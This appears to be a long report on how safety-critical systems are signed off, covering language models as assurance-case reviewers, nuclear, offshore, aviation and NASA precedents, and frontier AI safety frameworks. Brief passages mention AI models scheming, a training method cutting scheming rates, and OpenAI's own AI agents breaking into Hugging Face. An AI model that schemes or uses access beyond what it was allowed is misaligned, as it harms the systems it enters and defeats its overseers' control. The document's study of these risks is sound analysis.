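Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four language models review four published assurance cases. Each model scored each case from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect) on four criteria, such as whether it followed the rules of its notation and withstood criticism. Three kinds of prompt and five repeats brought the total to 960 reviews.

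The average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models did not agree on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. Kappa may exaggerate the disagreement because it treats ratings of 2 and 3 as a complete mismatch.

Differences of this size matter if a company uses a pass mark. Suppose a case passes with an average score of 3 or lower. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the four cases an average of 2.5 for argument comprehension and DeepSeek-R1 gave them 3.5, so the same cases would pass with one model and fail with the other. The prompt could also change the result, since GPT-4.1's average for following the notation rose from 2.7 to 3.45 when the prompt set out steps for the review.

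One of the researchers rated the 960 reviews and found that the step-by-step prompts made them much more informative. The four cases had no agreed list of flaws, however, so the ratings do not establish how many real flaws the models found. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them, partly because the models sometimes invented problems or gave generic advice. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. A fairer test could start from known errors. For example, two of the published cases that the researchers collected use the same label for more than one element, which a careful reviewer should notice.

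*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) used a more detailed marking scheme for doubts that language models raise. Human reviewers gave each doubt up to two points each for saying what is wrong, where, and why. In one example from the physics laboratory CERN, the doubt was that a safety case relies entirely on a single system to detect dangerous losses from a particle beam. Specific, reasonable doubts score higher and are easier to investigate, but a doubt could get full marks and turn out to be unfounded.

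Agreement among models is weak evidence too. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents try to refute each other's reports of software bugs. It documents three cases in which all the agents agreed on a wrong finding. The agents also unanimously rejected one real bug, which was kept only because the person running the system overruled them. A panel of similar models can also make the same mistake when reviewing a safety case, although that is a different task from finding software bugs.

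Language models write safety cases as well as review them. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared human-written assurance cases with ones generated by GPT-4o. The generated cases' links between claims and evidence scored 0.18 in one dataset and 0.50 in another, where 1 means a perfect match with the links in the human version. Ikhwantri and Marijan treat these scores as a measure of quality, though a case could link its evidence differently and still be sound. They also had GPT-4o add the links in a separate step, so the scores partly reflect how well it did that. Because the links show how the evidence is meant to support the conclusion, a reviewer of a generated case should check them with particular care.

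### Asking decision-makers to show what they understand

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. In an August 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues warn that this evidence is becoming less reliable as developers work faster and use AI to produce documents. They therefore want the person who signs the safety case to provide evidence that they themselves understand the system.

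The Personal Understanding Statement is itself a small assurance case, with the top claim that the signer understands enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why the company is considering this decision instead of another. For each of these, the signer should show five capabilities:

- **Reason:** trace how the evidence leads to the main claims.
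- **Explain:** retell the argument in their own words.
- **Predict:** say how the case would change if, for example, a piece of evidence became weaker.
- **Challenge:** come up with plausible doubts.
- **Revise:** say how the case would have to change to support the decision.

The proposed tests include having the signer defend the case without automated help and respond to a plausible but flawed answer from an AI system. The signer also records any unease about the case, and someone then looks for the cause of that unease. The final verdict on the signer's understanding can be "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient".

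Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's inventor. In the first scenario, the head of a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. The team hoped to build on Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, but that case covered only use inside Google. It also concerned severe harm, which an earlier review had taken to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team could not support the original plan, so it narrowed the agent's use, added controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the original claim could not have recommended this.

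The second scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. Barrett and colleagues only sketched how their method would apply. The argument covers a whole category of systems, so the signer would have to rely more on theory and indirect evidence than on tests of a particular system. The researchers concluded that their framework could still be used, but that such high stakes would require much more rigour.

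The tests have not been tried on real decision-makers, so the study cannot show whether people who pass them make better decisions. Writing the statements did reveal gaps in the team members' own understanding of the argument they had helped to build. In a large company, a chief executive might rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not resolve the further problem of how the executive could justify trusting the whole chain.

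### Presenting uncertainty to executives

Even an executive willing to study a case will usually see a summary first. Goodenough and colleagues quote a remark that practitioners often just mark pieces of evidence with traffic-light colours. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper recommends a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the extent of scientific agreement and the confidence figure, along with a short written explanation. An executive who saw a strong argument next to a low confidence figure would have reason to ask why.

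The wording of a probability can also affect the decision. Barrett and colleagues cite medical research in which patients were more willing to accept a treatment when told that 90% of people had no side effects than when told that 10% did. They recommend stating the chance of harm because the positive wording may encourage risk-taking. However, stating only the chance of harm pushes the executive towards caution instead of release. A reviewer who wants to leave the choice to the executive could state both figures.

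They suggest presenting possible losses as a curve showing how likely each level of harm is. "A 10% chance of losing more than $1 billion" could describe a system that would probably lose $1.1 billion or one that might lose $50 billion, and a curve would show the difference. They admit that their analysis of the cyber case could not produce such a curve. They have not tested their recommendations on executives, and they call for randomised trials in which the people who designed the graphics take no part in collecting feedback.

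### Thresholds and graded reports

None of these studies compared the decisions people make after seeing a verdict with those they make after seeing a graded report, so they cannot show which leads to better releases. They do suggest that a verdict can depend heavily on which person or model reviews the case. Suppose reviewers' confidence in the same case follows a bell curve with an average of 91% and a standard deviation of 4 points, about the smallest variation between runs of the language-model panel. One reviewer in six would then be confident enough to meet a 95% threshold. A developer who consulted three reviewers independently would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one who would pass the case.

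If the company has to report all three figures, the decision-maker can see the spread and take an average. Averaging removes some of the chance variation but none of the bias the reviewers share, and the decision-maker still has to set a threshold for acceptance.

Researchers could test whether the extra information helps by giving executives several safety cases with flaws the researchers had already identified. Half the executives would see only the verdict, and the other half would also see the confidence figures and remaining doubts. The researchers could then raise the stakes, for example by changing a limited release to publication of the model's files, and see which group reconsidered the flawed cases.

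## How regulated industries sign off, and what accident inquiries found

Regulated industries have decades of experience signing off dangerous systems, and public inquiries have examined some of the decisions that ended in disaster. British nuclear and offshore regulators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and aviation authorities all use thresholds, but they draw different conclusions when a system meets one.

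### Tolerable risk and reasonable practicability

British law requires anyone whose work creates a risk to reduce it as far as is "reasonably practicable". Engineers call this reducing the risk to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator, takes its test from a court judgment. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave it alone only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

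HSE places this test between two limits. In its 2001 policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, it treats a yearly chance of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. Below one in a million, it calls the risk "broadly acceptable". Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites such as large chemical plants, a company must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. Between the limits, it must argue the specific case, with more detail for higher risks. Below the lower limit, it can rely on codes and good practice if they are up to date and relevant.

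An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose that a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and that the plant will run for another 20 years. On average, the measure prevents

0.00009 × 10 × 20 = 0.018 deaths.

If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £36,000. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the Prime Minister (Fingleton, 2025), describes how the nuclear industry has interpreted "gross disproportion". At the upper limit, a company can refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times the benefit (£360,000 in this example). At the lower limit the factor is one, so the company can refuse any measure that costs more than £36,000.

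This is an expected-utility calculation with extra weight on safety and a limit on risk that no benefit can override. It leaves out the value of the plant's electricity, which helps justify tolerating any risk from the plant and so affects where the limits should be. It does include risks that a safety measure transfers to other people, which HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells companies to subtract from the measure's benefits.

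Fingleton found that, in practice, the nuclear industry often calculates how much a measure would reduce risk but rarely compares this with the cost, and that most ALARP assessments rest on qualitative argument.

### The dispute over proportionality

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors nine numerical targets, each with two levels. A new plant should at least meet the Basic Safety Level. If an existing plant does not, ONR considers shutting it down or restricting its operation, and the operator can continue only if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. The stricter Basic Safety Objective is the point beyond which further scrutiny would waste an inspector's time. Even beyond that point, the operator must make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

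Fingleton argues that companies have turned this stopping point for inspectors into a target for designers. One objective concerns the radiation dose to people outside the site. The regulator started from a one in a million yearly risk of death and assumed that each sievert of radiation adds a 5% risk of fatal cancer:

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts per year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because the industry's average doses had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had not changed much. If a regulator lowers a threshold whenever companies do better than it requires, the threshold no longer represents a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

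Fingleton gives two examples from the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese design. Some inspectors objected to the height at which the plant would lift spent fuel, and one suggested alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. After much delay and expense, the regulator accepted the original design. The developer also added costly air filters that reduced the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that limit is the public one of one millisievert a year, the filters lowered each exposed person's yearly risk of fatal cancer by about five in a billion. At £2 million per death prevented, this reduction is worth about a penny per person per year.

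According to Fingleton, companies make such changes because arguing with the regulator seems to cost more than giving in. Regulators also too often call a proposal "not good enough" without saying what would be. This supports setting explicit thresholds, since a company that does not know the standard will tend to do more than it requires.

The prime minister had asked Fingleton to find ways to speed up nuclear projects without compromising safety. His chapter on risk gives several examples of unnecessary caution but none of a regulator's challenge that identified a real danger, and the main text does not cite the evidence behind the examples. The examples show that excessive caution happens, but not how often, or how many accidents the same caution prevented.

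His recommendations would change both the limits and the balancing test. Ministers would decide what risk is tolerable, because that is a judgement about what society values. Regulators would treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless they had strong reasons not to, which would make the lower limit much more like an acceptance threshold. Between the limits, a new law would replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". Companies and regulators would consider, among other things, whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. The benefits of the plant would then count in individual decisions as well as in setting the limits.

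The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025: Government Response*, Shanks (2026) promised an expert panel on tolerability and aimed to finish the reforms by the end of 2027. *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, so the phrase may survive. ONR (2026) proposes replacing its numerical targets with "risk indicators" and its Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expects the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). Designers may aim for the new levels as they did for the old objectives.

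A paper by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), raises the possibility that the reforms might affect regulatory independence. In its reply to the taskforce, ONR (2025) had stressed that independent assessment remains central to its legal duties. Ministers have a better claim than inspectors to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they also want the power stations built. The arrangement is safest if ministers set the limits in advance and leave inspectors to judge whether a particular plant meets them.

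### Legal acceptance offshore

In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After Lord Cullen's public inquiry, Britain introduced regulations in 1992 that required a safety case for every offshore installation. Under the current 2015 regulations, a company cannot operate a production platform until the regulator has "accepted" its safety case.

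The operator must show that its management system is adequate to comply with safety law and that it has adequate arrangements for audits. It must also show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken or planned measures to control them as the law requires. According to HSE's guidance, acceptance means the regulator is satisfied with this approach, which should be able to control the risks if the operator carries it out as described.

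The regulator therefore accepts a conditional claim, much like the hedged claims that Betz recommends to scientists, and its inspectors check later whether the condition holds. Acceptance does not certify that the platform is safe or that the crew do what the document describes. The operator remains legally responsible for the risk and cannot use acceptance as a reason to stop reducing it.

Making acceptance a legal event also gives companies a reason not to revisit it. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they protect will ever read one. Companies are reluctant to revise them because revision reopens settled questions. Operators must review a safety case at least every five years and obtain a new acceptance for material changes, but those rules work only if someone is willing to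 call a change material.

### Numbers as one part of a judgement

American reactor operators use probabilistic risk assessment, which models the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely they are. Regulatory Guide 1.174, last revised in 2018, explains how the NRC uses the results when an operator asks to change the terms of its licence. The main measure is core damage frequency, the yearly chance of serious damage to the reactor's fuel.

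The NRC will normally consider a change that raises this frequency by less than one in a million per year. It will consider an increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the plant's total is below about one in 10,000, and it normally won't consider a larger increase. Suppose an operator wants to test its emergency generators less often, which would add four in a million. The NRC would consider this for a plant with a total of one in 20,000, but normally not for one with a total of one in 5,000. The guide's limits are ten times stricter for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early.

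A change that meets the numerical limits must also comply with the regulations, keep adequate safety margins, and preserve "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection that do not all depend on one another. The operator must then monitor the effects. The NRC does not treat the limits as exact, and it examines a proposal more closely as the estimate approaches them. Its staff also consider whether the model has left anything out.

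The guide's approach is close to the one Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI, in which risk thresholds inform decisions but do not determine them. Its requirement for defence in depth gives some protection if the risk model is wrong. The guide also tells staff to consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes. Otherwise, an operator could make ten changes that each added 0.9 in a million to the risk, for a total increase of nine in a million.

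The disadvantage is that an outsider can't predict the decision from the numbers. Two reviewers could agree on the estimated increase in risk but disagree about whether enough layers of protection remain. The NRC can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons, but a fixed limit would be easier to enforce against a reviewer who wanted to approve the change.

### Rigour instead of a probability

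Aviation authorities require any failure that would destroy an aircraft to be extremely improbable, which they usually interpret as a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Developers cannot show by testing that software meets this threshold, so the authorities instead expect a level of rigour that depends on how much harm a failure could do.

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has five levels. For Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, the developer must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the person who did the work must check 30 of them. Level D, for minor failures, has 26 objectives, two of which need independent checks. Level E has no objectives. The standard warns against converting a level into a failure rate. A general industrial standard, IEC 61508, uses four "safety integrity levels" in a similar way. It attaches failure rates to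 these levels, but controls mistakes in software design mainly by prescribing techniques.

An assurance level requires a list of tasks rather than an estimate of confidence. Auditors can more easily check whether a developer has done the tasks than check a confidence figure, and a manager cannot get a better answer by asking a more optimistic expert. However, knowing that two designs are both Level A does little to help a decision-maker compare their expected harm.

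Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to build a system to its safety requirements. They attribute failures in modern aircraft to flaws in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not addressed the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger an automatic system that pushed the nose down. Rigorous development helps engineers meet a specification, but it does not ensure that the specification is safe.

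This is a serious limitation for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general-purpose model has no full specification to check it against. They also warn that developers cannot reach the confidence a critical system needs by trying harder with everyday methods, because such systems require different methods of development and justification.

### Whose signature covers what

The four arrangements divide responsibility as follows:

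| Arrangement | Who signs | What the signature covers | Independent review | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plant | The operator approves its safety case; ONR permits major steps | Risks are within limits and ALARP | The operator's nuclear safety committee; ONR inspectors | Modifications, periodic reviews, new safety information |
| British offshore platform | The operator submits the case; the regulator accepts it | The arrangements can control major accident risks if carried out | An independent verifier of safety-critical equipment; the regulator | Material changes, five-yearly reviews |
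| Change to a US reactor licence | A company officer signs under oath; the NRC approves the change | The application is truthful; the change meets the rules and adds little risk | Peer reviewers of the risk model; NRC staff | Monitoring results, further changes, new NRC requirements |
| US airliner design | The manufacturer certifies compliance; the aviation authority issues a type certificate | The design meets airworthiness standards | Independent checks during development; the authority or its delegates | Reported failures, design changes, orders to correct a defect |

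In each case the company remains responsible for safety after the regulator signs off. The independence of the review varies, since some of the US aviation authority's delegates work for the manufacturer.

### Challenger: who had to prove what

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated the accident and published its report in June.

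The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned NASA in a teleconference that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. The forecast was much colder than the coldest earlier launch, which had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at least that warm. NASA managers criticised the evidence. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled their engineers, and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

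Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that this reversed the usual burden of proof. In a normal review, the contractor had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that evening the engineers felt they had to prove it was not. Suppose an honest assessor had put the chance of a failed seal at 10%. Nobody could have proved the launch either safe or unsafe, so the outcome depended on who had to prove their claim. Even a much smaller chance of failure would have justified waiting, since a short delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

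The evidence was also stronger than it looked. In the teleconference, participants compared flights on which the rings had been damaged, and damage had occurred in warm weather as well as cold. The commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had damaged rings, compared with all four of the launches at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would have been

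1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.0033,

or about one in 300.

The senior NASA officials who made the final decision received a verdict from the level below, but did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching or that its engineers still objected. NASA had formally listed the joint problem as a constraint on launches in 1985, but a manager had waived the constraint for each later flight, and no rule required anyone to tell top officials about the waivers.

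Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, examined NASA's risk figures in an appendix to its report. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, whereas working engineers gave figures closer to one in 100. Feynman noted that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA reasoned in one document that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was necessarily close to 1. Feynman asked whether NASA meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

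The shuttle's 24 earlier successes could not support the managers' figure. If each flight had a one in 100 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes in a row would still be 0.99²⁴, or 79%. Two of the shuttle's eventual 135 flights ended in disaster, or one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more disasters in that many flights would have been less than one in a million.

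A decision-maker who used the figure of one in 100,000 in an expected-utility calculation would have approved the launch without misgivings. The engineers' figure was also a probability, and it was roughly right. A review should therefore record how people arrived at each figure and what evidence would have led them to a different one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Over several years they had examined each new sign of damage, judged the risk acceptable, and used that judgement as the baseline for the next flight. She called this the "normalization of deviance". If she is right, following the rules more strictly would not have prevented the accident. The reviewers needed to re-examine claims they had already accepted, especially when new damage did not fit their original reasons for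 accepting them.

### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a duct carrying very hot air. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

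BAE Systems prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence (MOD) between 2001 and 2005. It should have identified the duct as a fire hazard serious enough to require action. Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and that the people responsible had wasted it. Most of them assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that.

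The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers had added the mid-air refuelling system and part of the hot-air ducting years after the aircraft entered service. Many of the safe flights therefore gave no evidence about the combination that probably caused the fire. A small fleet can also fly for a long time before a rare failure occurs.

Haddon-Cave described how the safety case passed through three organisations:

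- **BAE Systems** presented the work as complete in 2004, although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The review found that it deliberately did not disclose these proportions at the meeting where it asked the MOD to accept the work.
- **The MOD's Nimrod team** had given the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. It did not read the reports carefully, but signed off the work. It later rated the fire hazard from the duct as "tolerable" on the basis of a flawed assessment.
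- **QinetiQ**, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

Anyone who had counted the unresolved hazards would have seen that the safety case did not support its conclusion, so the decision was not a close judgement about confidence. Requiring 95% or 99% confidence would have made no difference, because nobody was checking the evidence against any standard. A graded report might have helped if it had put the number of open hazards on the first page and the person signing had read it.

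The three signatures also gave less protection than they appeared to. If three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8% if they work independently, but 20% if the second and third rely entirely on the first. In that second case, the extra signatures increase everyone's confidence without making a missed flaw any less likely.

Fingleton says that reviewers in Britain's defence nuclear programme repeatedly examine the same technical details. He would have the first line of review do most of the technical work. The second would check the process and examine high-risk areas, and the third would check that management arrangements work. That could save time, but Haddon-Cave found that the later reviewers in the Nimrod case trusted a process whose technical work was poor. A company that adopts Fingleton's division should have the second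 line examine some hazards of its own choosing, including ones that the first line has marked as low risk.

Haddon-Cave and Fingleton agree that safety cases have become too long and too remote from the people who run the equipment. Haddon-Cave wanted them to be succinct, proportionate and written largely by the organisation that would use them. Fingleton wants companies to return safety cases to their original purpose of supporting operation, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes updated guidance with the same aim. A shorter document is easier to read and challenge, provided it still includes the open hazards.

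### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She saw Nimrod as an example of this general weakness. She contrasted it with hazard analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and look for ways it could happen. If regulators do require an argument, she thought the people writing it should try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

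Haddon-Cave had a similar concern and proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the MOD reviewed and rejected them. In a paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues instead suggest reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases, which would be closer to a trial with a lawyer on each side.

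Supporters of safety cases accept much of the diagnosis. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the "primary hazards in assurance". They want authors and reviewers to search for defeaters and to record the refuted ones, so that later reviewers can see which doubts have been considered. They also describe arguments meant to refute the claim that the system is unsafe, and recommend "counter-cases" that argue against the main conclusion. These methods build Leveson's suggestion into the safety case. They work only if the people raising doubts want to find them, and a contractor with a deadline can easily fill a form with weak defeaters and refute them all.

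Another reply is that confirmation bias affects every method of approval. NASA had no safety case of the British kind for Challenger, yet its managers interpreted earlier flights as evidence of safety. The Boeing 737 MAX went through detailed certification based on prescribed standards. Abolishing safety cases would not make reviewers impartial, but safety cases may still make the bias worse.

A competent reader could have found the open hazards in the Nimrod safety case years before the accident, so the case failed by the method's own standards. Defenders of the method can therefore also argue that Nimrod was a bad safety case and is not evidence about good ones. That argument would be weak if people could identify bad safety cases only after an accident.

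Accident inquiries cannot settle whether safety cases improve safety, because investigators examine the safety cases that failed and rarely those that led a company to fix a fault. A fair test would compare similar systems approved with and without safety cases. Until someone does that, Leveson's criticism is strongest as advice about who should review a safety case. Someone other than its author should also look for flaws and have an incentive to find them.

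### What frontier AI has borrowed

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan compare these traditions with the safety cases that researchers have sketched for frontier AI. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' techniques.

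Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas in safety-critical engineering a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases tend to argue that a model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, not merely because test aircraft did not crash. They would like an AI safety case to include, for example, how the developer filtered dangerous material from the training data.

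The Nimrod case partly supports this complaint. BAE Systems wrote the safety case decades after the aircraft entered service, when an honest conclusion might have required expensive changes. An AI developer that starts its safety case after training faces similar pressure, because by then it has spent the money and announced the model. But a developer that starts early may still lack evidence. Engineers know how most design choices affect an engine, whereas an AI developer may not know until it tests the finished model whether filtering the data removed a dangerous ability.

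Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for linking evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Monitoring and a shutdown plan might limit the damage from a novel attack, but they do not show that the risk is zero. A reviewer who accepted the claim on that basis would be approving something much stronger than the evidence supports.

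Some of their recommendations would be easy to adopt, such as keeping a hazard log, which lists each known hazard and what the developer has done about it. Safety engineers also name a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said could reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the remainder may be part of the residual risk the developer accepts. Under British practice, even after such a large improvement, the risk owner would have to ask what else could reduce the remainder and whether the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

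Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel between safety integrity levels and the capability and security levels in AI developers' frameworks. Safety integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, while AI developers set their own levels under voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues think common standards for particular hazards would make the AI levels more useful, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels even in traditional engineering. A standard would also need techniques that reliably make a model safer, and researchers have much less experience with those than aviation engineers have with checking software.

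A longer version of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* considers how to assess a risk of existential catastrophe. If the harm is effectively infinite, even a tiny probability makes the risk infinite. The paper suggests that ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") eases this difficulty, because a risk owner may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, so the risk owner could never stop adding safeguards.

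British regulators apply ALARP's balancing test below an upper limit on risk and can stop an activity above it, so a company also may not run an intolerable risk in normal operation because reducing it would be expensive. A developer that borrowed ALARP without the limit could release a very dangerous model whenever making it safer cost too much. The principle can guide a release decision only after somebody has put a finite value on the harm and set a maximum probability for it. The Challenger and Nimrod inquiries are good reasons not to leave either task to the team that wants to launch.

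## What frontier AI rules require before sign-off

Frontier AI developers have mostly written their own rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind permits outside release of a model only after an acceptable assessment against its capability thresholds.

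### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors.

| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | The calendar (every three to six months), or a significantly more capable model | A deployment that might reach a capability threshold not yet dealt with | Deployment of a model the laws cover |
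| What the company must show | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Who recommends | Internal experts | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | The same group, with outside experts where appropriate |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | As in the Preparedness Framework |
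| Who else has a say | The Board and the Trust must approve if comparison with competitors plays a major role | The Board may reverse the decision | The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees risk for EU purposes |
| What the company publishes | A risk report, with redactions | Test results, safeguards and reasons for the decision | The framework itself and details of each assessment |

The decision at OpenAI is sign-off in the full sense because the chief executive, or a delegate, explicitly accepts any residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group is a weak check on that person, who appoints its members and chair and can decide without it. Anthropic divides the decision between two people, but both work for the company.

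Anthropic must also obtain an external review when a risk report covers a model past its threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they are free to publish their disagreements. They comment on the report but do not approve it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the Board and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive will normally have signed by then. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish earlier in future.

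Anthropic does not publish a risk report with each new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves each release, and may rely on an analysis several months old if the model is not a significant advance. That is sensible if the new model resembles the old one, but somebody has to judge whether it does, and if they wrongly decide that it does, nobody will write the fuller analysis.

### Capability thresholds as acceptance rules

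The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by attacking well-defended systems when given only a goal.

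A review proceeds as follows:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it set in advance.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains.
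4. The group recommends release, more testing, or different safeguards or conditions of release. The chief executive decides.

The second step is an acceptance rule. Once the group accepts that a model is below High, the framework requires no special safeguards, whether the group was 90% or 99% sure. The fourth step is closer to decision use, because the group considers the residual risk and can recommend something between full release and refusal.

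OpenAI makes the second step more cautious by treating one round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this approach for a model called Astra. This reverses the burden of proof that the engineers faced before the Challenger launch. But the company still needs a number, or at least a judgement, for how small the chance must be before it counts as ruled out. By the break-even rule, if missing a dangerous model would be 9,999 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, the company should treat a model as dangerous whenever the chance that it has crossed the threshold is above 0.01%. No set of tests could realistically rule out a chance that small.

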